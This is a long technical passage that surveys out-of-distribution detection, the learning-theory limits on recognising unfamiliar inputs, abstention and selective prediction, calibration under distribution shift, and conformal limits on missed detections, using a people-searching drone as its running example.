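Li and colleagues accept that these scores can do reasonably well on benchmarks, and newer models do better. Barkley and colleagues used an unchanged DINOv3, a vision model that had learned its features without class labels, and measured the Mahalanobis distance from each input to a single average of the familiar data. With the largest version they tried, AUROC averaged 0.991 over six pairs of small-image datasets. The argument about cars and trucks applies less to this model, because its training did not favour discarding features that fail to separate a few labelled classes.

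Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble the known classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* calls these images "near" and more distinct ones, such as textures, "far". On its two near sets for ImageNet, the same method scored 0.865 and 0.908. The average on these sets rose with model size, from 0.707 for the smallest DINOv3 model in the study to 0.797 for the middle one and 0.887 for the largest. Among image-text methods, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.98 to 0.99 on a test with classes from ImageNet, compared with 0.934 for MCM using an ordinary image-text model.

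How hard the problem looks depends heavily on the test images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 scores on one strong classifier, EVA02-L, and took the best score for each test set:

| Unfamiliar images | Share accepted as familiar (FPR@95) |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, hand-checked photographs | 16.9% |
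| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The results at the top of this table support the case for OOD detection. If the drone strays over the sea or its camera ices over, the change will probably be closer in difficulty to the plants than to the bottom row, and a score that takes little compute and catches most such cases is worth having. The bottom row is also deliberately hard. It consists of 655 pictures that ImageNet's annotators had mistaken for one of the known classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that they had labelled "electric ray".

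There are reasons to discount the better figures. Nobody can pick the best of 21 scores for a set of images before the images arrive. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21K before its final training, which probably helped it with ImageNet-OOD for the reason given above. The pictures in most of these sets also come from different sources than the familiar ones, so a score can succeed by detecting a difference in style. The Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures don't offer this clue because they come from ImageNet itself.

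Flaws in the benchmarks can also make methods look worse than they are. Several older test sets contain images of objects from the known classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. When Rozumnyi and colleagues combined cleaned samples from eleven sets, FPR@95 was 12.2%. In Balachandran (2026), *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a detector for scanned documents scored an AUROC of 0.326, which is worse than chance, but the supposedly unfamiliar class, office memos, was in the training data. The same detector scored 0.911 after retraining without memos.

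Balachandran treats this as a flaw in one benchmark that better construction can remove, separate from the problem that Li and colleagues describe. The problem they describe remained after the correction. Across 19 clean tests, a classifier with access to labels could pick out the unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it.

The image-text results suggest that the missing information might come from the list of names the model is given. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best image-text model with a general list of extra names still accepted 69% of the unfamiliar pictures. When Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model suggest 20 close relatives of each known class, about 19,600 names in total, the share accepted fell to 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it fell to 6%. The model's features were enough to tell the objects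 apart, but the list had to include the right names, as it does for detectors that search by name.

### Tolerating a shift or flagging it

A system should flag a new class, but it is less clear how it should treat a covariate shift. Engineers try to make detectors recognise people in snow, at dusk and from unusual angles. The better they succeed, the less a detector's output changes when conditions do. Li and colleagues point out that this conflicts with using the same output to detect the change. A detector that handled snow perfectly might give no sign that it was snowing, but the detector would not need to flag the snow.

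*OpenOOD v1.5* therefore describes an ideal system that keeps working under covariate shift and flags only new classes, and includes tests of both. Existing scores fall far short of this. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that methods with near-perfect results on a classic benchmark got much worse when the familiar images included some with a changed appearance. A score based on simple, low-level image statistics solved the classic version almost perfectly, so the methods might have been detecting a different style of picture rather than new classes.

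*ImageNet-OOD* found the same bias with ImageNet models. The detectors scored distorted photographs and artistic renditions of known classes as less familiar than clean photographs of unknown classes.

This is a defect for someone looking for new species, but it may be closer to what the drone's operator needs, since a person is always a known class and fog is what hides them from the detector. However, a score that reacts to every change in appearance would also raise an alarm over a light dusting of snow that doesn't affect detection, and operators soon learn to ignore alarms like that.

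Under a third standard, which *ImageNet-OOD* calls failure detection, a system should accept an input if the model classifies it correctly and reject it otherwise, whatever caused the error. It should therefore flag a covariate shift such as snow only if the shift makes the model fail. This standard is harder to apply to an empty picture, because there is no label to check. The warning would have to depend on how much the snow lowers the detection probability, which none of the scores above estimates. In these tests, the scores also rate whole pictures, so one oddly shaped person among thousands of ordinary paving stones might hardly affect them.

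## Is it provable that some unfamiliar inputs cannot be recognised?

Learning theorists have proved that no formula can recognise every kind of unfamiliar input unless its designers assume something about the inputs that training left out. Finding a better formula than the scores in the last section may therefore not be enough. Theorists have also worked out which assumptions make recognition possible, and some of these are more plausible than others for a camera in a new place.

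### The learning problem

A program trains on examples from one distribution, the familiar one. In use, a share α of its inputs comes from a second distribution, of which it has had no examples. It has to accept the familiar inputs and reject the others. Its risk is the share of all inputs on which it errs:

R(h) = (1 − α) · P_in(h rejects x) + α · P_out(h accepts x)

Here h is the program's rule, and P_in and P_out are probabilities under the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, a rule that rejects 5% of familiar inputs and accepts 30% of unfamiliar ones has a risk of 0.045 + 0.03 = 0.075. This is only slightly better than accepting every input, which has a risk of 0.1.

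The designer knows a family of possible pairs of distributions, but not which pair the program will meet. The problem is learnable for that family if a single training method gets close to the lowest possible risk on every pair, given enough familiar examples:

E[R(A(S))] − min R(h) ≤ ε(n) for every pair, with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

A(S) is the rule that method A produces from a sample S of n familiar examples, and E is the average over samples.

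Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, first let the family include every possible pair. Learning then fails because some pairs overlap. Suppose each picture is reduced to one number, with familiar pictures spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. If α is 0.1, the best rule accepts everything up to 1 and has a risk of 0.05. If α is 0.9, that rule has a risk of 0.45, and it is better to reject everything above 0.5. The training examples are the same in both cases, so a learner cannot tell from them which rule to use.

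AUROC does not depend on α, but overlap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures also prevents any score from guaranteeing a high AUROC. Suppose again that the familiar pictures lie between 0 and 1, and that the unfamiliar ones lie either all in the lower half or all in the upper half. A score that ranks the upper half as more familiar has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The two figures add up to 1 for any score, because the two halves together have the same distribution as the familiar data.

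The drone's operator may not need a warning about a picture of a new courtyard if it could just as well have come from an old one. But Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even without such overlap, when no input is possible under both distributions. Their theorem concerns sets of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible combination. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning succeeds when there are labelled examples of every class, but here it guarantees failure if every input is rejected by at least one classifier and there is no limit to how many inputs a classifier can accept.

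Fully connected neural networks can be guaranteed to learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but the number of possible colour pictures of 640 by 480 pixels has about 2.2 million digits. The classifiers would also need to represent almost every way of dividing those pictures into two groups, which no network of practical size can do. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

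### A hole too narrow to notice

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, make the task easier by allowing any classifier and by considering a weaker, non-uniform kind of learning. In uniform learning, the designer can state in advance a number of examples that is enough for every pair in the family. In non-uniform learning, the number needed can vary between pairs without limit, and the program may keep drawing examples until it has enough.

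Even non-uniform learning is impossible if the designer assumes only that the two distributions have disjoint supports. (The support is, roughly, the set of inputs that a distribution can produce.) The proof compares two scenarios on a line:

- In the first, familiar inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every unfamiliar input is 2.
- In the second, the familiar inputs leave a tiny hole somewhere between 0 and 1, and every unfamiliar input falls on one point inside the hole.

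Suppose the program stops after 1,000 examples. If the hole is 0.00001 wide, there is a 99% chance that the sample would be the same in both scenarios, so the program has to treat them alike. Let q be its average chance of accepting a point between 0 and 1. In the first scenario, it rejects a share 1 − q of familiar inputs, so its risk is (1 − α)(1 − q). In the second, the hole can be at a point that the program accepts with a probability of at least q, so its risk is at least αq. Changing q to lower one of these values raises the other, and they are equal at q = 1 − α, where both are α(1 − α). No method can guarantee a lower risk. When α is 0.1, the limit is 0.09, only slightly below the risk of 0.1 from accepting everything.

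This result also disproved the 2022 paper's conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever some available classifier separates the two distributions perfectly.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

Garov and Chaudhuri describe a cautious procedure for any family of pairs. The program considers every pair that could have produced its examples, and accepts an input only if none of those pairs puts it on the unfamiliar side:

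B(S) = ⋂ (complement of the support of D_out), over all pairs whose familiar support contains S

If the true pair is in the family, this procedure never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it may reject nearly all familiar ones. If the only assumption is that the supports are disjoint, it accepts only exact copies of its examples.

Non-uniform learning succeeds if there is a minimum gap between the supports, meaning that every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The program can then safely accept everything within τ of an example, and as examples accumulate, these accepted zones cover nearly all the familiar data. If the familiar data also fit within a known diameter R, uniform learning succeeds. The proof divides the space into cells so small that one example makes the whole cell safe, then counts how many examples it takes to reach every cell that matters.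 For inputs made of n numbers, there are fewer than (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ cells. With R = 1 and τ = 0.05, this limit is 40 cells for n = 1, 3,200 for n = 2 and about 10²¹ for n = 10. Real pictures probably occupy a tiny part of the space, so many fewer examples might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so a camera meets the condition on diameter. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is harder to justify. Snowfall can thicken gradually, leaving no gap between the heaviest snow in the training data and the lightest snow outside it. Whether there is a gap also depends on how the program measures distance. In the features of Li and colleagues' small network, for example, there was no gap between familiar cats and unfamiliar dogs. Nobody can establish that a gap exists from the familiar pictures alone, because it also depends on pictures that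 haven't been taken yet.

Assuming a smooth density can replace assuming a gap. A density f is Hölder continuous if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ, which limits how steeply it can rise. If the unfamiliar density is smooth and is zero wherever familiar inputs occur, few unfamiliar inputs can lie close to any given familiar one. On a line with C = 2 and γ = 1, at most 0.5% of them fall within 0.05 of a given familiar point. Alternatively, the familiar density can be the smooth one, and the program then accepts only regions where many examples fell. The assumption that the unfamiliar density is smooth may fail for a fixed camera in a new place, because the camera produces thousands of nearly identical pictures, and their density rises very steeply.

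Without a limit on diameter, uniform learning is impossible even with a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this with a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learning method works for every problem. Their proof uses 3N points, spaced further apart than the gap, of which a random 2N are familiar and the rest unfamiliar. A program that draws N examples has seen at most half of the familiar points, and it cannot tell the others from the unfamiliar ones. For some division of the points, its risk is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. When no more than a third of inputs are unfamiliar, the program cannot guarantee a lower risk than it would have by accepting everything.

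Assuming that the familiar support is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, is enough for learning on a line but can fail in a plane. On a line, the program can accept everything between its smallest and largest examples. In a plane, the equivalent is to accept the polygon around the examples. But if nearly all familiar inputs lie on a circle and only a few lie inside it, every such polygon misses nearly all of them, however many corners it has. Learning becomes possible again, though only non-uniformly, if the familiar distribution has a density, because the boundary then holds no share of the data.

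*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related task. The program knows a class of possible rules and receives only examples that the true rule accepts. The safe strategy is again to accept an input only if every rule consistent with the examples accepts it. This strategy usually produces a rule outside the class, and fewer classes are learnable if the program must output a rule from the class.

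Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, show that the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove or disprove that a program that makes no random choices can learn one such class. This has no consequences for cameras, because the class needs an uncountably infinite set of inputs and a program that can make random choices is able to learn it.

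### Looking at the new place before answering

All the results so far concern programs that must fix their rule before they see any unfamiliar input. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the program examine a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting and abstain on some of them. They also require the program only to avoid mislabelling unfamiliar inputs, not to recognise them.

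Suppose the correct rule labels a number "positive" if it lies between two unknown endpoints. The training data have positives from 0.4 to 0.6, and negatives below 0.2 and above 0.8. A new input of 0.7 could be either, so the program abstains. An input of 50 is unlike anything in training, but it must be negative, so the program can safely answer.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension:

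1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such classifier.

This provably works because the correct rule belongs to the class and agrees with h on every training example. If h were still wrong about many of the remaining inputs, the search could have found the correct rule, so it would not have stopped.

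With n labelled and n new examples, a VC dimension of d and a failure probability of δ, the program abstains on at most a share ε* of familiar inputs and mislabels at most 2ε* of the new ones, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For the intervals above, d is 2. If δ is 5%, 10,000 examples of each kind limit abstentions to 13% and errors to 26%, and a million of each limit them to 1.5% and 3.1%. But if d is also a million, the formula gives a figure far above 100%, which is no guarantee. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so the theorem gives them no useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

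The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows the classifier and the training data picks the new inputs. An adversary who finds one input that causes an error can repeat it thousands of times, which defeats any program that decides where to abstain without examining the new inputs. Rejectron decides after examining them, when the repeated inputs form a suspicious cluster.

There is no comparable limit on how often the program abstains in the new place. The only limit is that the abstention rate there is at most the rate on familiar inputs plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If every picture there is new, the program may abstain on all of them and still satisfy the theorem.

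A drone could meet the first requirement by photographing a whole village before its software judges any one picture. The second requirement is that the correct label depends only on the picture, and in the same way everywhere. Pictures of people in snow meet this requirement because the correct label is still "person". The child under the awning does not, because a photograph with the child hidden there and an identical one with nobody there would need different labels. The guarantee can therefore cover whether a person is visible, but not whether one is present.

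The error rate is also an average over the batch. If 300 of 10,000 pictures show a person, a program that misses all of them but makes no other errors has an error rate of 3%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole place

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) describe a program that compares labelled training examples with unlabelled ones from the new place, then accepts or rejects the place as a whole rather than judging each input. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate there. If the two sets of inputs come from the same distribution, it must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

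The aim was to find algorithms that run in reasonable time. Rejectron must repeatedly find the classifier with the fewest errors, which is intractable even for some very simple classes of classifiers. Testable learning has efficient algorithms for half-spaces, which are classifiers that divide the inputs with one flat boundary, but these algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a bell curve.

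Some assumption of this kind now appears unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) that, without assumptions about the distributions, rejecting whole places is computationally as hard as abstaining on single inputs. When a program rejects a place, it has detected some difference between the two samples. Their method amplifies that difference until it can divide the inputs into three regions: those where the program accepts, those that almost only the new place produces, and those that almost only training produces. It then abstains on the regions specific to the new place. The result implies that an efficient method for half-spaces would also solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. Klivans and colleagues found one way to avoid this difficulty, which is to let the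 program obtain the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it encounters the new place.

The original definition also allows a program to reject any place that differs at all from the training data, as every real place does. A tolerant version requires the program to accept places with small differences too. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives algorithms for this version, again under assumptions about the training inputs.

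The guarantees in these models are weaker when no classifier in the class is perfect, because they then include a term λ. This is the lowest sum of training error rate and error rate in the new place that any one classifier in the class can achieve. Earlier methods guaranteed an error rate of at most λ plus the best training error, plus a small ε. If the best classifier errs on 5% of inputs and the new place is identical to the old one, λ is 10% and the guaranteed maximum is 15% plus ε.

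Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra 5% by having the program minimise a different quantity:

SMAE(h) = max over f of [P_new(h disagrees with f) − training error of f]

The program can estimate this without labels from the new place. The error of h there is at most SMAE(h) + λ, because h can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best classifier or where that classifier is wrong. Stavropoulos also gives the first general account of how many examples this kind of learning needs.

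But the guarantee still depends on λ, which in general nobody can estimate without labels from the new place. Suppose that every long shape under a cloth in the training pictures was a rolled carpet, and that in the new village such shapes are people asleep. The new pictures could be indistinguishable from the training pictures, so the program would accept the village. The guarantee would still be correct, because λ would be large, but the operator would have no way of knowing that λ was large.

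### The worst case and the typical one

An impossibility theorem of this kind proves that every method fails on at least one pair of distributions in the family, but not how often such pairs occur. A real change such as nightfall is unlike a case where every unfamiliar input falls inside a hole 0.00001 wide. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detection methods may do well on benchmarks because real data have convenient properties, such as a gap, and because nobody picks the test images to defeat a particular method. They expect an analysis of average risk to give more positive results, but leave that analysis to future work.

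Calculating an average requires a list of the new places a system might meet and how likely each one is, which the familiar data do not contain. Benchmarks supply a list of sorts, but results depend heavily on what is in it, as Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests showed. A drone's designers could get a more relevant average by testing it in many villages, as long as the next village is like those.

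## Does letting a model abstain make its other answers reliable?

Rejectron's guarantee depends on abstention, which *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes as the way around the hardness of learning under arbitrary shift. The usual way to abstain is much simpler. The model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the input to a person. A drone's software could cut its photographs into tiles, send the low-confidence ones to an analyst and label the rest itself, but then nobody would check the tiles it labels empty.

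The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the best possible trade-off between errors and abstentions. Chow put a cost on each. According to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, the best strategy is to abstain whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs t, the rule is:

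answer if max P(class | x) ≥ 1 − t, otherwise abstain

With t = 0.1, the model answers only when its best guess has a probability of at least 90%.

Missing a person in a drone image is far worse than making an analyst look at a tile. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the software should call a tile empty only when the probability of a person is below 0.1%. The software must then tell a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.5%, and nobody can check whether it does without thousands of labelled tiles. Chow also assumed that the probabilities were correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that his rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

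### Trading answers for accuracy

Selective prediction, the modern form of Chow's idea, drops the costs and measures two quantities. A selection function g(x) equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains, and the loss ℓ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

answer rate = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Selective risk is the error rate on the inputs the model answers. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and should also lower the risk. The risk–answer-rate curve plots one against the other.

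A model achieves the ideal curve if it is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. If such a model is right on 84% of inputs, it can answer 84% of them without error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) summarises a 2010 result by El-Yaniv and Wiener, who showed that a model can approach the ideal curve with enough data. The result requires noise-free labels and a class of models that includes the correct rule, and real systems rarely meet either condition.

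Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave up the ideal curve and asked for a guarantee instead. Their method takes a trained network and a target error rate, and learns a threshold from labelled examples:

1. Sort the examples by the network's confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle and count the errors above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate b that could plausibly produce so few errors.
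4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold so that the network answers more often. If not, raise it. Then return to step 2, until the search has narrowed to one threshold.

With k errors among m answers, b solves this equation, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ

If the network makes no errors in 1,000 answers and δ is 0.1%, the equation becomes (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so b is 0.7%. (Trying several thresholds raises this a little.)

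On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the method guaranteed an error rate below 1% while the network still answered 78% of the time. On ImageNet, it guaranteed that the right class would be among the network's top five guesses in 98% of answers, and the network answered almost 60% of the time. Softmax confidence also worked better on ImageNet than a more complex score, which measures how much the output varies when the network is run repeatedly with random parts switched off. When the network answered 60% of the time, 10% of its first guesses were wrong with softmax confidence, compared with more than 20% with the other score.

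Abstention therefore works well on familiar data if the goal is a low average error rate, but an operator looking for people has a different goal.

### A low error rate with a high miss rate

Suppose 50 of 1,000 tiles show one person each. The detector finds 40 of the people and raises no false alarms, so it would call the other 960 tiles empty, but 10 of them contain a person. It now abstains on the 100 of those 960 tiles where it is least confident, and an analyst checks them and finds 4 of the 10 missed people.

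| | Without abstention | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles called empty | 960 | 860 |
| Tiles called empty that contain a person | 10 | 6 |
| Error rate among tiles called empty | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Share of the 50 people declared absent | 20% | 12% |

The detector's confidence was useful here, because checking 100 random tiles out of the 960 would have led the analyst to about one person instead of four. But the software still classified 12% of the people as absent, even though its error rate looks excellent.

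The two percentages differ because they have different denominators. The 0.7% divides the six misses by 860 tiles, nearly all of which were easy, and the 12% divides them by 50 people. A guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's limits the first kind of percentage. Even a 2% limit on all 900 answers would allow 18 errors, and 18 missed people would be more than a third of the 50.

The six remaining misses are the ones where the detector was confident. Sending the analyst every tile that scores between 0.1 and 0.3 catches the man by the tree, who scored 0.28, just under the threshold. People the classifier scored as background with near certainty are still marked as empty tiles, as is the child under the awning, who left no trace in the pixels. Widening the band catches more people, but the number of tiles the analyst has to check rises steeply, because the last confident miss may have one of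 the lowest scores.

### Calibration and ranking

Abstention depends on confidence tracking accuracy, which can mean two things. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It ranks well if its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, whereas the risk–answer-rate curve depends only on ranking.

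A calibrated model may be useless for abstention. If a program gave every tile in the example a 5% chance of containing a person, it would be perfectly calibrated but would provide no reason to send one tile to the analyst rather than another. The standard fix for miscalibration, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, this made confidence scores much better calibrated but left the distance from the ideal curve largely unchanged, because it barely alters how inputs rank by confidence. Averaging several separately trained networks changed the ranking and brought the largest improvement.

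Rabanser and Papernot attribute the rest of the gap to inputs that are ambiguous to anyone, models too weak to learn the right rule, small samples, imperfect training, and changes in the data after training. These changes are the hardest to deal with in advance, because an abstention threshold chosen on familiar data may give a quite different error rate in a new place.

### Confidence under shift

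*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of this kind. It tested models on photographs distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on photographs with little or no distortion, but the ECE grew significantly as the distortion increased. Averaging the predictions of several networks also gave worse results as distortion increased, but it held up best under strong distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

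Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features, on classifying overhead images. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clear images, average accuracy was 84% and ECE was below 0.04 for the typical encoder. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 15% and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly always because the models were too confident. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not help. For encoders trained on satellite or aerial pictures, ECE under moderate cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Those encoders were also more overconfident than ones trained on ordinary photographs.

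Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention cannot remove confident errors, partly because the benefit of dropping the least confident 10% of answers shrank to nothing. Some of that is arithmetic. When only 15% of answers are right, even a perfect ranking could raise accuracy to no more than 17% by dropping a tenth of them. A fairer measure is the excess risk, the average height of the risk–answer-rate curve above the ideal one. The last column of this table gives the excess risk that a random ranking would have at the same average accuracy:

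| Simulated cloud | Accuracy | Excess risk, ranked by confidence | Excess risk, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.038 | about 0.15 |
| Level 3 of 5 | 34% | 0.187 | about 0.37 |
| Level 5 of 5 | 15% | 0.201 | about 0.28 |

Using confidence to decide when to abstain removed about three quarters of the avoidable risk on clear images, half under moderate cloud and less than a third under the heaviest cloud. Confidence still helps separate right answers from wrong ones under heavy cloud, but less well. The threshold is the more immediate danger, because a cut-off chosen on clear images lets through many wrong answers when accuracy falls more than confidence.

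This study simulated its distortions and trained only a small classifier on top of fixed encoders. Retraining the whole model might work better. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a training method with a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of distortion on two collections of small photographs, though a lower ECE does not necessarily mean better ranking. Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the small classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. This roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. An operator might accept that result, since needless doubt about clear images only takes up an analyst's time.

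A model's confidence also does not reliably fall when it receives less evidence, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found when it gave the vision-language model Gemini a third of a video's frames.

### The Air Force test

The best-known military example is an experimental target recogniser that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The recogniser had learned from data in which a sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

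Simpson called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. If its typical confidence was 90%, a rule that made it abstain below 80% would not have prevented most of its errors. The change of angle is a covariate shift, like the one that makes detectors less accurate when they move from the ground to the air. A drone's view changes in this way whenever it climbs or turns its camera.

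The account is weak evidence because Simpson did not give the number of images or explain what counted as a correct answer, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. But the 65-point gap is within the range that Lehmann and colleagues measured under heavy cloud, so it is not implausible. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that the US military's Maven system identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures do not include Maven's confidence, which an abstention rule would need.

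### Confident errors in particular groups

Average figures can also hide harm that abstention does to one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which models rely on a misleading clue. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

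Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results varied:

- On photographs of faces, where the task was to name the hair colour and gender was the misleading clue, the group's accuracy fell. The more confident the model was about these people, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
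- On pairs of sentences, answering only half the questions raised the group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstention removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on 1, the model is right 84% of the time, and abstaining whenever confidence is below 1 raises accuracy on the remaining answers to 96%. If it is centred on −0.5, the model is right 31% of the time, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 18%, because most of the confident answers are wrong. For bell curves, abstention raises accuracy in groups where the model is right more than half the time and lowers it in groups where the model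 is right less than half the time.

A detector used to search for people might have learned to associate them with an upright shape. Letting it abstain could then lower its overall miss rate while it still confidently missed nearly everyone lying on the ground.

Training the model to do equally well on every group largely solved the problem in Jones and colleagues' tests, and abstention then helped all the groups. But someone has to identify the groups and label them in the training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty often concentrates in under-represented groups, so the model abstains on them more often. For the drone, this would help if an analyst looked at the extra tiles, but it would be a serious problem if nobody had time to review them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that researchers usually check fairness only for a few broad groups,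 which leaves smaller ones unexamined. It proposes abstaining only where the data give enough evidence to rule out both possible answers, instead of relying on the model's confidence.

### Setting a limit on missed objects

Since a low error rate does not ensure a low miss rate, a better approach is to limit misses directly. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, does this by choosing the detector's threshold on labelled calibration images. For each image i and threshold τ, let L_i(τ) be the share of the objects in it that the detector misses. Lowering τ can only reduce these losses. With n images and a limit of α on the average share missed, the method picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

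[L_1(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 stands for the next image, on the pessimistic assumption that the detector will miss everything in it. With 99 images and a limit of 10%, the losses may add up to at most 9. If they add up to 14 at a threshold of 0.3, 9.6 at 0.2 and 7.8 at 0.1, then 0.1 is the highest of the three that passes. With fewer than nine images, no threshold can pass, because the extra 1 alone exceeds the limit.

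This works for any detector, however poor its confidence scores, as long as a low enough threshold meets the limit. The proof assumes only that the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, so that each of the n + 1 images was equally likely to be the new one. The average share missed is then at most α.

The average covers both new images and possible calibration sets. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that the guarantee may not hold for a particular image, and that a guarantee for each image is impossible without further assumptions. A system can meet a 10% limit while missing 2% of people in open courtyards and half of those in shaded ones, if shaded courtyards are rare.

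The choice of loss matters just as much. If tiles without people count as losses of zero, the detector in the example above has an average loss of 1% even before it abstains, although it misses 20% of the people. Calibrating only on tiles with people avoids this. One of Andéol and colleagues' losses compares the number of boxes with the number of objects and ignores where the boxes are, so a false box on a bush can offset a missed person. Their later steps enlarge the boxes to contain the objects and list the possible classes for each. In every version, as with recall, a person fully hidden from the camera cannot count as missed.

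Errors in claims of absence may be most naturally counted over whole images. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) limits how often a detector raises no alarm for an image that shows fire or smoke. A version for detecting people would limit how often a detector draws no boxes on an image with someone in it.

### The price of the limit in bad weather

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how many false alarms a standard detector, YOLOv8x, produces when missed objects are limited to 20%. They tested it on traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, sand and snow. With one threshold for all weather, the detector exceeded the limit in fog, missing 25% of objects. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses at about 19%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

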